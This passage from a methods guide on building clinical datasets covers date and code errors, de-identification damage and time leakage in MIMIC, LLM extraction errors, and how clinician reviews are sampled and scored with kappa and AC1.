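Each of those dates was valid, but an unusual number fell on the 4th or 1st of the month. The hospitals had collected more data in April 2020 and January 2021, the peaks of two waves of the pandemic, than at other times, and the swap turned the month numbers, 4 and 1, into days. Some patients also appeared to have died before admission. Breger and colleagues therefore swapped the day and month in all the affected fields at those hospitals instead of correcting only the impossible dates. They also recovered dates that Excel had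 stored as a count of days since 1900, such as 43,831 for January 1, 2020.

Local codes can also cause errors that go unnoticed. The same project asked hospitals to enter 0 for female and 1 for male, but one hospital used 1 for male and 2 for female. The original program kept that hospital's men as male but changed its women to "unknown". Correcting this raised the number of women in the database from 1,162 to 2,064. The same hospital had also entered the code for a past heart attack for all 1,872 of its patients, and Breger and colleagues deleted all its entries in that column. Counting each code separately for each hospital reveals both errors, while counts for the whole database may only look odd.

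Even international codes need checking. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) gives each kind of laboratory test a standard code, but MIMIC's makers removed their LOINC column in version 2.0 after users found errors in it. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* found that some hospitals had entered text under codes meant for numbers, often to mark a measurement as invalid. A script can catch this if it has a list of the units and value type each code allows.

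### Section headings damaged by de-identification

A team inside a hospital can split notes into sections before it removes names, but MIMIC's users have to split text that the removal has already damaged. *MIMIC-IV-Note* used two programs, one based on rules and one on a neural network, and removed everything that either program flagged. This catches names that only one program misses, but it also removes any harmless word that either program flags by mistake. In an earlier test on radiology reports, the method found 99.9% of identifying details, but that figure does not measure how many harmless words it removed.

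Some of the missing words were in headings. Schwethelm and colleagues often found "Discharge ____", which could be "Discharge Condition" (how the patient was) or "Discharge Disposition" (where the patient went). If a script fills in "Condition" when the missing word was "Disposition", it records a destination such as "Home" as the patient's medical condition.

The team identified most damaged headings by position, because the sections of these summaries nearly always come in the same order. If the order is medications, disposition, diagnosis, for example, a damaged heading between medications and diagnosis must be the disposition. The method fails when a neighboring heading is also damaged or missing. It left 5,461 ambiguous cases, which the team settled by reading the text under the heading. The team had already excluded notes with disordered or severely incomplete sections, so the method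 may work less well on an unfiltered set.

Software can test automatically whether each section appears at most once and in the expected place, and whether its content agrees with any coded field on the same subject. For example, MIMIC has a separate field for where the patient went after discharge, and Schwethelm and colleagues suggest using it to flag mismatches.

Missing words inside a section are harder to restore. De-identification software may remove "Parkinson's" because it looks like a surname. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* points out that notes may refer to a nursing home only by its name, which de-identification removes, so a model could no longer tell that the patient lives in one. Some builders then tidy the text by deleting long runs of underscores, which also removes the sign that something is missing. *CURA* (2026), which describes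 a method for predicting patients' risks from notes, reports doing this. It is safer to keep the underscores, count how often they occur in each section, and enter "unknown" where they hide the fact in question.

De-identification also changes numbers. MIMIC records the age of every patient over 89 as 91, so any formula that uses age will be slightly wrong for most of them.

### Leakage in time

Retrieval can cause errors even when every value is correct. One such error is leakage in time, which means giving a model information that nobody had yet at the moment it is supposed to make its prediction.

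Suppose a model must diagnose a patient who has just arrived with abdominal pain. The discharge summary contains one examination from admission and another from the day the patient went home, often under the same heading. The later one mentions a healing surgical wound on the lower right side, so a model that receives both can answer "appendicitis" without diagnostic skill. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore recorded whether each examination was done at admission, during the stay, at discharge or at an unknown time, so that people using the data can leave out the later ones.

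Diagnosis codes leak in the same way, because coders assign them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict something about a patient's current stay. In 37 of them (40%), the model received codes from that stay, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. The team then trained a model to predict death in the hospital from the codes alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.976. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors.

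The main test is to fix the moment of prediction and remove everything that entered the record later. This requires the right timestamp. MIMIC's laboratory table has one time for the sample and another for the stored result, and a doctor cannot act on a result before it is available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the storage time. In the data for *TWICE*, 10.15% of notes had a service time earlier than their creation time. Correcting this lowered the average AUROC of a simple comparison model by only 0.001, but that model received each note's type and not its text, and the text would probably leak more.

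Filtering records by timestamp cannot remove every clue to the outcome, because a progress note from the day before a death may already describe the decision to stop treatment. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48, but acknowledges that this also discards some of the most informative notes.

Text written after the diagnosis is harder still to deal with, even if it describes the patient's arrival. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, had four LLMs choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients in MIMIC. The LLMs were right in 25.4% of cases when given the emergency department's arrival record and the patient's earlier history. They were right in 39.7% when given a benchmark-style summary that one of them had written from the discharge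 summary, and in 45.3% when given the discharge summary's own account of the history. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts did not narrow the gap. Replacing them with a placeholder gave a simpler text classifier an extra clue, and its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Hager and colleagues had used such a placeholder in MIMIC-CDM, where they replaced diagnoses with three underscores, the same mark that MIMIC uses for names.

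The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because MIMIC lacks emergency doctors' bedside notes and some of the extra information may be things patients said on arrival. Zhu and colleagues advise builders to use only what staff had recorded by then, or to publish a score based on that information next to the main one.

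## Errors made when facts are extracted from notes

An accurate note that is exported undamaged can still yield a wrong label, because a person or program can make mistakes when turning its sentences into fields. Suppose a doctor writes about a woman with palpitations: "Denies chest pain, father had a stroke at 62, start apixaban if monitor shows atrial fibrillation." Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and apixaban is a blood thinner that helps prevent them. A program that only searches for medical terms would record chest pain, stroke, apixaban and atrial fibrillation, although as far as the doctor knows, none of them applies to the patient that day.

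| Words in the note | Correct fact | False fact | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | No chest pain | Chest pain | Missed negation |
| Father had a stroke at 62 | Father had a stroke | Patient had a stroke | Wrong person |
| Start apixaban if monitor shows atrial fibrillation | Possible future treatment | Patient has atrial fibrillation and takes apixaban | Wrong timing |

### Extraction by fixed rules

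Every extraction starts from a schema, a list of the fields to fill in and the values each may take. Facts that don't fit the schema can't be recorded correctly. If its table of medicines allows only "current" and "past", neither value is correct for the apixaban in the example, and the program has to leave the drug out.

Fixed rules search for patterns of characters, which works well for text that always looks the same, such as "Sex: F". Rules can also deal with context to some extent. *ContextD* explains how the ConText algorithm does this and presents a Dutch version of it. By default, ConText marks each condition as recent and present in the patient. It then searches the sentence for trigger phrases that change these defaults. "No signs of" negates every condition from there to the end of the sentence, and "ruled out" negates every condition before it. Certain other phrases shorten these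 ranges, and a separate list contains phrases that only look like negations, such as "no change in".

In the example, "denies" correctly negates the chest pain, but it also negates the father's stroke unless a listed phrase ends its range. "Father" likewise applies to everything after it, so the program might record that the father has atrial fibrillation. Developers can fix such a mistake by adding a phrase to a list, and the rules will then give the same result every time. However, developers cannot foresee every wording.

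### Extraction by a language model

An LLM's prompt contains instructions, the schema and the note. Schwethelm and colleagues found that current LLMs can interpret medical abbreviations without help, so the researchers' instructions mostly cover doubtful cases. The prompt for physical examinations instructs the LLM to mark the category for medical devices "abnormal" whenever a patient has a drip or a catheter. Someone who uses this field as a label without reading the prompt could mistake an ordinary drip for a sign of disease. Under the same prompt, the LLM identifies unlabeled numbers by their typical ranges, although 98 could be an oxygen level in percent or a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Adding more instructions sometimes made the results worse, because the LLMs began to apply the exceptions to simple cases.

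The LLM's answer has to fit the schema exactly, or the next program may be unable to read it. Constrained output ensures this. As the LLM writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, the software blocks any token that would break the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested the method with five small models on 14 nonmedical tasks. All format errors disappeared, but one model that had to fill in an email wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body. The software accepted this because the schema only required the body to be text.

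Constraining the output of LLMs had little effect on how accurately they extracted medical facts in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026). The LLMs extracted 113 kinds of facts from case reports, and the constraint changed the scores of seven models by no more than 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum answer length mattered more. When the researchers raised it for models they had trained on the task, scores rose by 0.05 to 0.09 and fewer lists of facts were cut off.

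After the LLM answers, a validator checks the fields against fixed rules. If it finds an error, it sends the LLM a description of the problem and a request for a new answer, usually up to a set number of times. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested this with three LLMs on 320 invented cases, and the share of answers in the required format rose from 89% to 99%. Many of the original failures were harmless, such as writing "BD" instead of "BID", both of which mean twice a day.

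Shen did not test whether the answers were medically correct, and retrying after a validation error can create false facts. The schema had fields for whether someone had checked the patient's allergies and drug interactions, and the validator accepted only "true". An LLM that entered "false" received an error message and could pass only by changing the answer to "true", even if nobody had done the check. A validator should therefore reject only impossible values. Schwethelm and colleagues' validators flagged examinations that were marked "normal" but listed abnormal findings. They also flagged implausible measurements but left them unchanged, because the doctor might have written those values.

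Many projects have to select from a patient's notes before extracting facts, because the whole record is too long for an LLM. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (Klusty, Solie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for notes similar in meaning to the question and splits them into overlapping parts if they are still too long. If the search misses the only note that mentions a stroke, the LLM cannot find the stroke.

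### Combining rules and language models

A mixed system uses rules where they suffice and an LLM for the rest. Schwethelm and colleagues used only rules for three sections of the discharge summary, such as the patient's sex, and only an LLM for five, such as past medical history. They tried rules first on five more. For the patient's condition at discharge, the rules removed every phrase they recognized, and the LLM processed the whole section if any text was left. Rules were enough for 99% of allergy sections but only 20% of sections on major procedures. The last three sections, including the account of the hospital stay, varied too much to split into fields, so the team kept them as plain text.

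### Types of extraction error

Schwethelm and colleagues distinguish four main types of error, including omissions and fabrications. An omission leaves out something in the note, such as the insulin in a list of medicines. A fabrication adds something that the note does not support. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) describes a small model that listed "fever or chills" because the patient's white blood cell count seemed to imply it.

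An extracted fact can stay close to the wording of the note but change its clinical meaning. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports that an LLM misread a word test result written as "8 / 30 secs". It took the 30 for the patient's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a dementia test on which 30 is a perfect score. A clinician found only 11 errors in 600 extracted scores.

In a wrong-attribute error, the fact is right but a detail attached to it is wrong. In one of Schwethelm and colleagues' examples, the note prescribed a single dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the table showed a daily dose with no end date. Recording the father's stroke as the patient's would also be a wrong-attribute error. A related error is putting true information in the wrong field. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the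 model filled in "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, compared with only 3 times in the reference answers.

LLMs also tend to make vague notes more precise. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a system for building timelines from mental health notes, reports that about half of the errors in meaning either made a tentative statement more definite or added a detail, such as "twice daily" for a drug when the note gave no schedule. These additions are plausible, so doctors can easily overlook them when comparing the result with the note.

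Counting a gap as a "no" can also distort a medical score. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) gives the example of hemoptysis, or coughing up blood, which adds points to a score for the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. A program that counts it as absent when the note does not mention it may put a patient in too low a risk category. MedCalc-Bench treats all missing inputs this way. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test with business documents, avoids the confusion by giving a field three possible states: filled with a value, explicitly empty, or missing from the output.

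### Precision, recall and F1

Most extraction studies report positive predictive value and sensitivity under the names precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) and recall (the share of the facts in the notes that the program found). F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Klusty and colleagues compared an LLM's answers with experts' reading of 100 patients' records. The experts found that six patients had had a stroke. The LLM identified three of them and wrongly reported a stroke in 11 other patients, so its precision was 3 of 14 (21%), its recall was 3 of 6 (50%), and its F1 was 0.30. It still agreed with the experts on 86 of the 100 patients, but 83 of those had never had a stroke, and F1 does not count correct negative answers.

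These figures are very rough because they are based on only six strokes. When the experts rechecked some of the disagreements across the study's five conditions, they found events that they had missed and the LLM had correctly reported, so the LLM's true precision may have been higher.

F1 can also measure how well a program handles context. *SIFR annotator* reports that a French version of ConText detected negated conditions with an F1 of 0.84 to 0.86, and conditions affecting someone other than the patient with an F1 of 0.79 to 0.91. LLMs do not need lists of trigger phrases, but they can still misread negation. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of how well LLMs find errors in medical texts, reports that the models occasionally reversed the meaning of phrases such as "no evidence of".

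### Accuracy across 300,720 discharge summaries

MIMIC-Note-Extract, which Schwethelm and colleagues released in October 2026, is one of the largest tests of these methods. The dataset covers 16 sections of 300,720 discharge summaries. Three doctors checked the ten sections for which the team had used an LLM at least some of the time. For each section, they compared the extracted items with the notes from 171 admissions, making 13,744 judgments in all.

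| Section | Items correct | Admissions with every item correct |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Medications on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Major procedures | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Chief complaint | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Discharge condition | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Discharge diagnosis | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
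| Pertinent results | 92.2% | 89.5% |

In past medical history, fewer than 1 item in 20 was wrong, but more than a quarter of the patients had at least one error, which matters to anyone who needs a complete list.

Omissions were the most common error. The doctors found 231, about half of all errors, mostly in physical examinations and past medical histories. They also found 157 wrong attributes, 42 altered meanings and 14 fabrications. In 10 other cases, an excerpt from the test results began or ended on the wrong line.

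The percentages leave out 992 judgments that an item was ambiguous, nearly all of them about medicines. Many notes gave incomplete doses, and one doctor routinely marked these items as ambiguous while the others approved them. Counting all of these judgments as errors would lower the accuracy for discharge medications from 97% to about 74%, but this would be too harsh because the reviewers agreed that the LLM had extracted everything the notes contained. Still, the extracted data will often lack exact doses.

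The doctors did not review what the rules had extracted, so the 99.8% for allergies seems to describe only the allergy sections that went to the LLM, which were fewer than 1% of the total. MIMIC's coded fields offer a partial check on the sections processed by rules alone. They matched the extracted value in 99.96% of admissions for sex, 99.2% for the hospital service and 96.9% for the place the patient went after discharge. A mismatch is not necessarily an extraction error. Most of the 122 mismatches in sex involved patients whose notes mentioned a gender transition or a transgender identity.

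### Questions that take interpretation

The doctors in that study checked whether an LLM had copied facts correctly from one section of one document. Many labels require more than copying, because the answer is spread over several documents or depends on a definition. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on a registry of heart procedures, for which trained abstractors fill in hundreds of fields per patient. Two certified abstractors answered 232 questions about 25 patients and settled their disagreements by discussion. Before seeing any LLM answers, they also sorted the questions by how much interpretation each one needed. The LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for simpler questions, Claude Haiku 3.5. The table covers the 157 questions that applied to at least 20 patients.

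| Type of question | Example | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given or event occurred | Drug prescribed at discharge | 62 | 96.1% |
| Condition present or absent | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Measurement | Hemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Frailty | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of an event | Arrival at the hospital | 4 | 62.0% |

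The averages hide large differences between questions. The LLM was right about high blood pressure in every patient but about a past heart attack in only 68%, since some patients had merely reported one and some heart tracings showed damage of uncertain age. It gave the right arrival time for 5 of the 25 patients, because the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each record a different time. It gave the right reason for the procedure, which depends on symptoms, heart tracings and blood tests together, for only 3. The average for timing is the least certain because it comes from four questions, on which accuracy ranged from 20% to 88%.

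The LLMs were prompted to decline when unsure, but they declined only 1% of the time, and about 5% of the time on timing questions. Dataset builders therefore cannot rely on an LLM to flag the labels that need a human check.

Matheson and colleagues doubt that the LLMs failed because the hard questions had no clear answer, since the two abstractors agreed on about 98% of all answers before discussing them. However, most of those answers were to easy questions, and the team did not measure agreement on the hard ones separately. Both abstractors also worked for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and may have shared habits that abstractors elsewhere do not.

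For most questions, the test was easier than working with a full record because abstractors had already chosen which types of document the LLM would see. In a pilot with three patients, an LLM found an average of 89 possibly relevant documents for each question about medical history, and it could answer the question from fewer than half of them.

Clinicians often know which of these documents to trust but find it hard to put that knowledge into a prompt. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked with seven cancer research teams that set up 14 extraction tasks, 12 of which ran into obstacles. One team wanted the LLM to take each patient's cancer stage from the diagnosis section of the pathology report, not from the patient history summary in the same report. Adding an instruction only partly solved this. When the same team asked whether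 a cancer had come back, the LLM returned conflicting answers from different notes, and the researchers found no way to reconcile them within the system.

### Errors by people and by local models

Many hospitals do not allow patient records to leave their own computers, which rules out the largest LLMs. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant working by hand with three smaller models that run on a single machine. They filled in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The reference standard was a set of answers that expert sonographers had double-checked.

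The research assistant filled in 98.4% of fields correctly, compared with 86.0%, 80.5% and 78.9% for the three models. At these rates, the assistant would get about 3 fields wrong per report, and the best model about 26. Fields correctly marked "not mentioned" also counted as correct, and marking these is easier than finding a value.

The assistant and the best model made different kinds of mistakes. The assistant rarely misunderstood a report but sometimes broke the rules for data entry, for example by writing the three dimensions of a nodule in one field instead of three. The model was accurate on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but less so on free text (80.0%) and fields with fixed options (77.3%), where it had to interpret negations and match different terms for the same finding. These four figures cannot be simple averages over all fields, because 157 of the 185 fields have fixed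 options, which would make the overall accuracy about 78%, not 86%. The ranking is still plausible and resembles the pattern in the heart registry.

Li and colleagues suggest having software check dates and numbers by rule and having people review the fields that need interpretation. Better instructions did not seem able to replace these checks. Telling the model which seven fields were most important raised its average accuracy from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change compared with the differences between reports.

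### How errors add up in a score

Medical scores combine several facts, and one wrong fact can spoil the result. Suppose that a score needs eight facts, and that a program extracts each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one fact makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all eight are right is:

0.97 × 0.97 × … × 0.97 (eight times) = 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

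About 22% of patients will have at least one wrong input, although every single field looks very accurate.

Real errors are seldom independent, because a difficult note causes several at once. In the ultrasound study, the best model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports. Some of these had an unusual layout, which led to one error after another, and others were full of negations and conditions. Errors also clustered in the discharge summaries. The doctors judged about 17 items per physical examination, and 95.2% of items were correct. If the errors had been independent, about 43% of examinations would have been free of mistakes, but 81% were. Differences in the length of examinations can explain only part of this gap.

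When errors cluster in the same patients, more patients have none. In the example with eight facts, the share of patients with all eight right could range from 76%, if no patient had more than one error, to 97%, if every error fell on the same 3% of patients. But the patients with many errors may be the ones for whom the score matters most. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 LLMs on an index that adds up points for chronic diseases. Depending on the model, they gave the right total for 34% to 79% of patients overall, but for only 34% to 56% of the most seriously ill group. Sicker patients have more diagnoses, so there are more chances to make an error.

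The calculation also assumes that all eight facts are equally easy to extract. If seven are extracted with 97% accuracy and the eighth is a past heart attack, which the LLM in the registry study got right 68% of the time, the chance of getting all eight right falls to 0.97⁷ × 0.68, or about 55%. Dataset builders should therefore measure the accuracy of each input to the score separately, or check complete sets of inputs, instead of relying on an average.

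A wrong input does not always change the result, because many scores only sort patients into broad groups such as low, moderate and high risk. An LLM can also extract every fact correctly and still get the score wrong. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eleven LLMs extracted risk factors for heart disease almost perfectly from invented cases but were only moderately good at assigning the final risk category. When ordinary code calculated the risk from the extracted facts, agreement with the correct answers improved for every model. Invented cases are tidier than real hospital letters, so extraction would probably cause a larger share of the errors in practice. It still makes sense to use an LLM only to extract the facts and to use code for the arithmetic, provided that someone has checked the code's formulas.

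## How to have clinicians check a dataset

Dataset builders who want to know how many of their labels are wrong usually ask clinicians to check a sample. The result depends on what the clinicians see, which cases they receive, and whether they work out each answer themselves or approve an existing one. A team should decide all this in advance and stop changing the dataset before the check starts. Schwethelm and colleagues froze their extraction program before three doctors reviewed its output, and they did not correct the errors the doctors found. If a team improves its program on the same cases it uses for the final check, the program will look more accurate than it is on other cases.

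### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a dataset contains the label "earlier stroke: yes" for a woman whose discharge summary mentions "h/o CVA". A reviewer could see only the label, the label with the discharge summary, or the label with her whole chart.

| Reviewer sees | Errors the reviewer can find | Errors the reviewer will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | Impossible values, such as a creatinine of 132.6 mg/dL | Anything plausible |
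| Label and source note | Differences between the two, such as a father's stroke recorded as the patient's | False statements in the note |
| Label and whole chart | Contradictions between documents, such as a later scan that ruled out the stroke | False statements that nothing in the chart contradicts |

Comparing a label with its source note is quick and is the right way to test a program that extracts labels from notes. But to judge whether a patient really had a stroke, the reviewer needs at least the rest of the chart, and some errors will remain even then.

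Checking against the whole chart takes much longer. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) gave physicians access to complete charts, which contained a median of 400 notes per patient and in one case 9,319. Reviewers can't read thousands of notes to check one answer, so they have to search or skim, and they may overlook the same note that the program overlooked.

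The review form should include an option such as "cannot tell" so that reviewers don't have to guess when a note is unclear. The team also has to define when to use it, or reviewers will apply it differently, as Schwethelm's doctors did with incomplete doses. A trial run on 10 or 20 cases, which the team then leaves out of the results, can reveal such differences early.

### Anchoring and approval rates

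Reviewers can approve or reject a proposed answer, or they can work out the answer blind, without seeing the proposed one. Approval is faster, but seeing an answer first can bias reviewers toward it, an effect called anchoring. If a note contains two different creatinine values, a doctor who is shown a kidney function of 53 will probably look for a value that fits, while a doctor who has to calculate the result is more likely to notice that the values differ.

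Much of the evidence on anchoring to LLM answers comes from outside medicine. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that LLM suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would be influenced less. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labeled the emotions in short texts. When they saw an LLM's labels, they agreed with the LLM and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. Without the LLM's labels, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers resumed showing them. The comparison began with only 40 texts, and clinicians checking facts may behave differently.

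Even without anchoring, approval rates tend to overstate correctness. To reject a label, a reviewer has to find something wrong with it, whereas a tired or hurried reviewer can approve it without finding anything. Suppose 85 of 100 labels are correct, and a reviewer approves all of them but notices only 10 of the 15 errors:

approval rate = (85 correct labels + 5 unnoticed errors) ÷ 100 = 90%

The check missed a third of the errors. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. A very strict reviewer could instead reject many correct labels, so a team cannot correct approval rates by subtracting a few points from each.

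Blind review avoids anchoring, which is why Ye and colleagues used it when physicians recalculated disputed medical scores. When a physician's answer differs from the label, the label may still be right, because the physician may have made a mistake or used another version of the formula. Someone therefore has to look at the case again.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) combines the two methods. Its annotators labeled what short texts in several languages revealed about the speaker, and made their own judgment before they saw the LLM's. The LLM found some clues that people had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was a vegetarian. A medical team could do the same by having a doctor record whether the patient had a stroke, showing the doctor the label and its evidence, and then asking again, keeping both answers. If this is too slow for the whole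 sample, the team can do it for a random part and compare the approval rate there with the rate in the rest.

### Random and targeted samples

In a random sample, every label has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate estimates the rate for the whole dataset. A targeted sample concentrates on labels that are likely to be wrong, such as those two programs disagree about. Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels as suspicious, and 40% of the flagged labels and 2% of the rest are wrong. The dataset then contains 400 + 180 = 580 errors, a rate of 5.8%. A doctor will find about 40 errors by checking 100 flagged labels, compared with about 6 by checking 100 random ones.

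Targeted checks are therefore much better for repairing a dataset, but the 40% error rate among flagged labels would greatly overstate the error rate of the whole dataset. The same caution applies to the MedCalc-Bench audit, because Ye and colleagues gave physicians 50 labels that differed greatly from the recalculated ones. Checking only flagged labels would also miss nearly a third of the errors in the example. To estimate the overall error rate, a team can sample both flagged and unflagged labels and weight each group's error rate by its share of the dataset, which gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

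When a condition is rare, the team should draw one sample from the "yes" labels and another from the "no" labels. If 2% of patients have had a stroke, a random sample of 171 patients will include only about three or four who have, which is too few to tell whether the "yes" labels are reliable.

### How many cases to check

The size of a random sample depends on the accuracy that the team expects and on the margin of error that it will accept. The usual formula, for a confidence level of 95%, is:

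number of cases = 1.96² × expected accuracy × (1 − expected accuracy) ÷ margin²

Schwethelm and colleagues expected an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 170.7, which they rounded up to 171

Halving the margin to 3 points would take about four times as many cases, or 683. A team that doesn't know what accuracy to expect can enter 50%, the most cautious value, which gives 267 cases for a margin of 6 points. The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 171 cases give about the same margin for 10,000 discharge summaries as for 300,000.

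The formula is meant for independent cases, but errors cluster in difficult notes, so treating the three doctors' 13,744 judgments as separate cases would have made the results look too precise. To avoid this, Schwethelm and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of 171 whole admissions from the original 171, allowing repeats, and measured how much the accuracy varied. The margins of error for single items ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points. The margin for the share of admissions with a completely correct past medical history was 6.4 points, slightly more than planned, because that share was only 73%.

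The formula breaks down when reviewers find no errors at all. An accuracy of 100% would give a margin of zero, as if the sample had proved the dataset perfect. It makes more sense to ask how high the true error rate could be if 100 random cases contained no errors. At an error rate of 3%, each case has a 97% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 100 are correct is:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

If 3% of all labels were wrong, a team checking 100 cases would still find no errors about once in 20 tries. Zero errors in 100 cases therefore cannot rule out an error rate of about 3%, which would mean roughly 9,000 faulty records among 300,720 discharge summaries. When reviewers find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so a team needs 300 clean cases to support a claim that less than 1% of labels are wrong. This assumes that the reviewers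 notice every error. If they notice only two in three, the limit for 100 clean cases rises to about 4.5%.

### Several reviewers and their disagreements

Having two doctors review every case shows how much the result depends on the reviewer, but halves the number of cases that the same amount of work can cover. As a compromise, Schwethelm and colleagues had two doctors independently review 50 of the 171 cases for each section, and one doctor review the other 121.

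The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can change the outcome considerably, for example when each reviewer independently misses a third of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct labels.

| Rule for keeping a label | Errors that stay in the dataset | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 33% | 5% |
| At least one of two approves | 56% | 0.3% |
| Both of two approve | 11% | 10% |
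| At least two of three approve | 26% | 0.7% |

Adding a second reviewer can make the result worse if one approval is enough. The figures are optimistic for rules that require more than one approval, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so reviewers will often miss the same ones.

When reviewers disagree, having another expert adjudicate is usually better than taking a vote, because the one reviewer who objects may have found the decisive scan report. The adjudicator should read the source record and each side's reasons. Some disagreements will turn out to be slips, but others will show that the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a brief stroke-like attack counts as a stroke. The team then has to clarify the instructions and recheck similar cases. It should keep the reviewers' original labels, because the settled labels don't show which cases were difficult.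 It should also send the adjudicator some cases on which the reviewers agreed, because otherwise it won't find errors that they all missed.

### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Researchers usually report how often their reviewers agreed, along with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. The two most relevant here, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, can give opposite impressions of the same review. Suppose two doctors check 100 labels:

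| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| First doctor rejects | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 94% of the labels. But each of them approves 97%, so they would agree almost as often if they handed out their approvals at random. The expected agreement would be 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this figure, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

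kappa = (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ −0.03

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these doctors did very slightly worse than chance. AC1 has the same form but uses a different figure for chance agreement, 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582:

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.0582) ÷ (1 − 0.0582) ≈ 0.94

The figure is so low because AC1 is based on the assumptions that reviewers guess on only some cases and that a very uneven split between approvals and rejections means they rarely guess.

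The doctors never rejected the same label, but neither the 94% agreement nor the AC1 of 0.94 shows this. If all six rejections were justified, each doctor missed at least half of the errors. Kappa does reflect the problem, but it doesn't show that both doctors approved 94 labels, and it depends on very few cases. The next table keeps the six disagreements and changes only how many of the other 94 labels both doctors reject.

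| Labels rejected by both | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.47 | 0.93 |

Kappa rises by 0.25 when the doctors reject just one item in common. AC1 barely changes, and falls slightly as the doctors begin to find the same errors.

Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer kappa or AC1. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 because kappa can be close to zero when reviewers agree on most cases. In their example, three reviewers classified 57 clinical trials. Their agreement on whether a trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. However, a low kappa was a useful warning when the reviewers classified the trials' designs. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78, and Zec and colleagues acknowledge that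 the reviewers lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs.

Vach and Gerke (2023) give a more extreme example in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two reviewers each approve 90% of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is 0.76. On a popular verbal scale for kappa, 0.76 counts as "substantial" agreement, but Vach and Gerke warn against applying that scale to AC1. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate either statistic and see how many cases both reviewers rejected.

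The agreement rate also depends on whether a case is a single item or a whole admission. In Schwethelm's study, pairs of doctors agreed on 90% of the single items in past medical histories, but on every item in only 56% of admissions.

### How three recent benchmarks used clinicians

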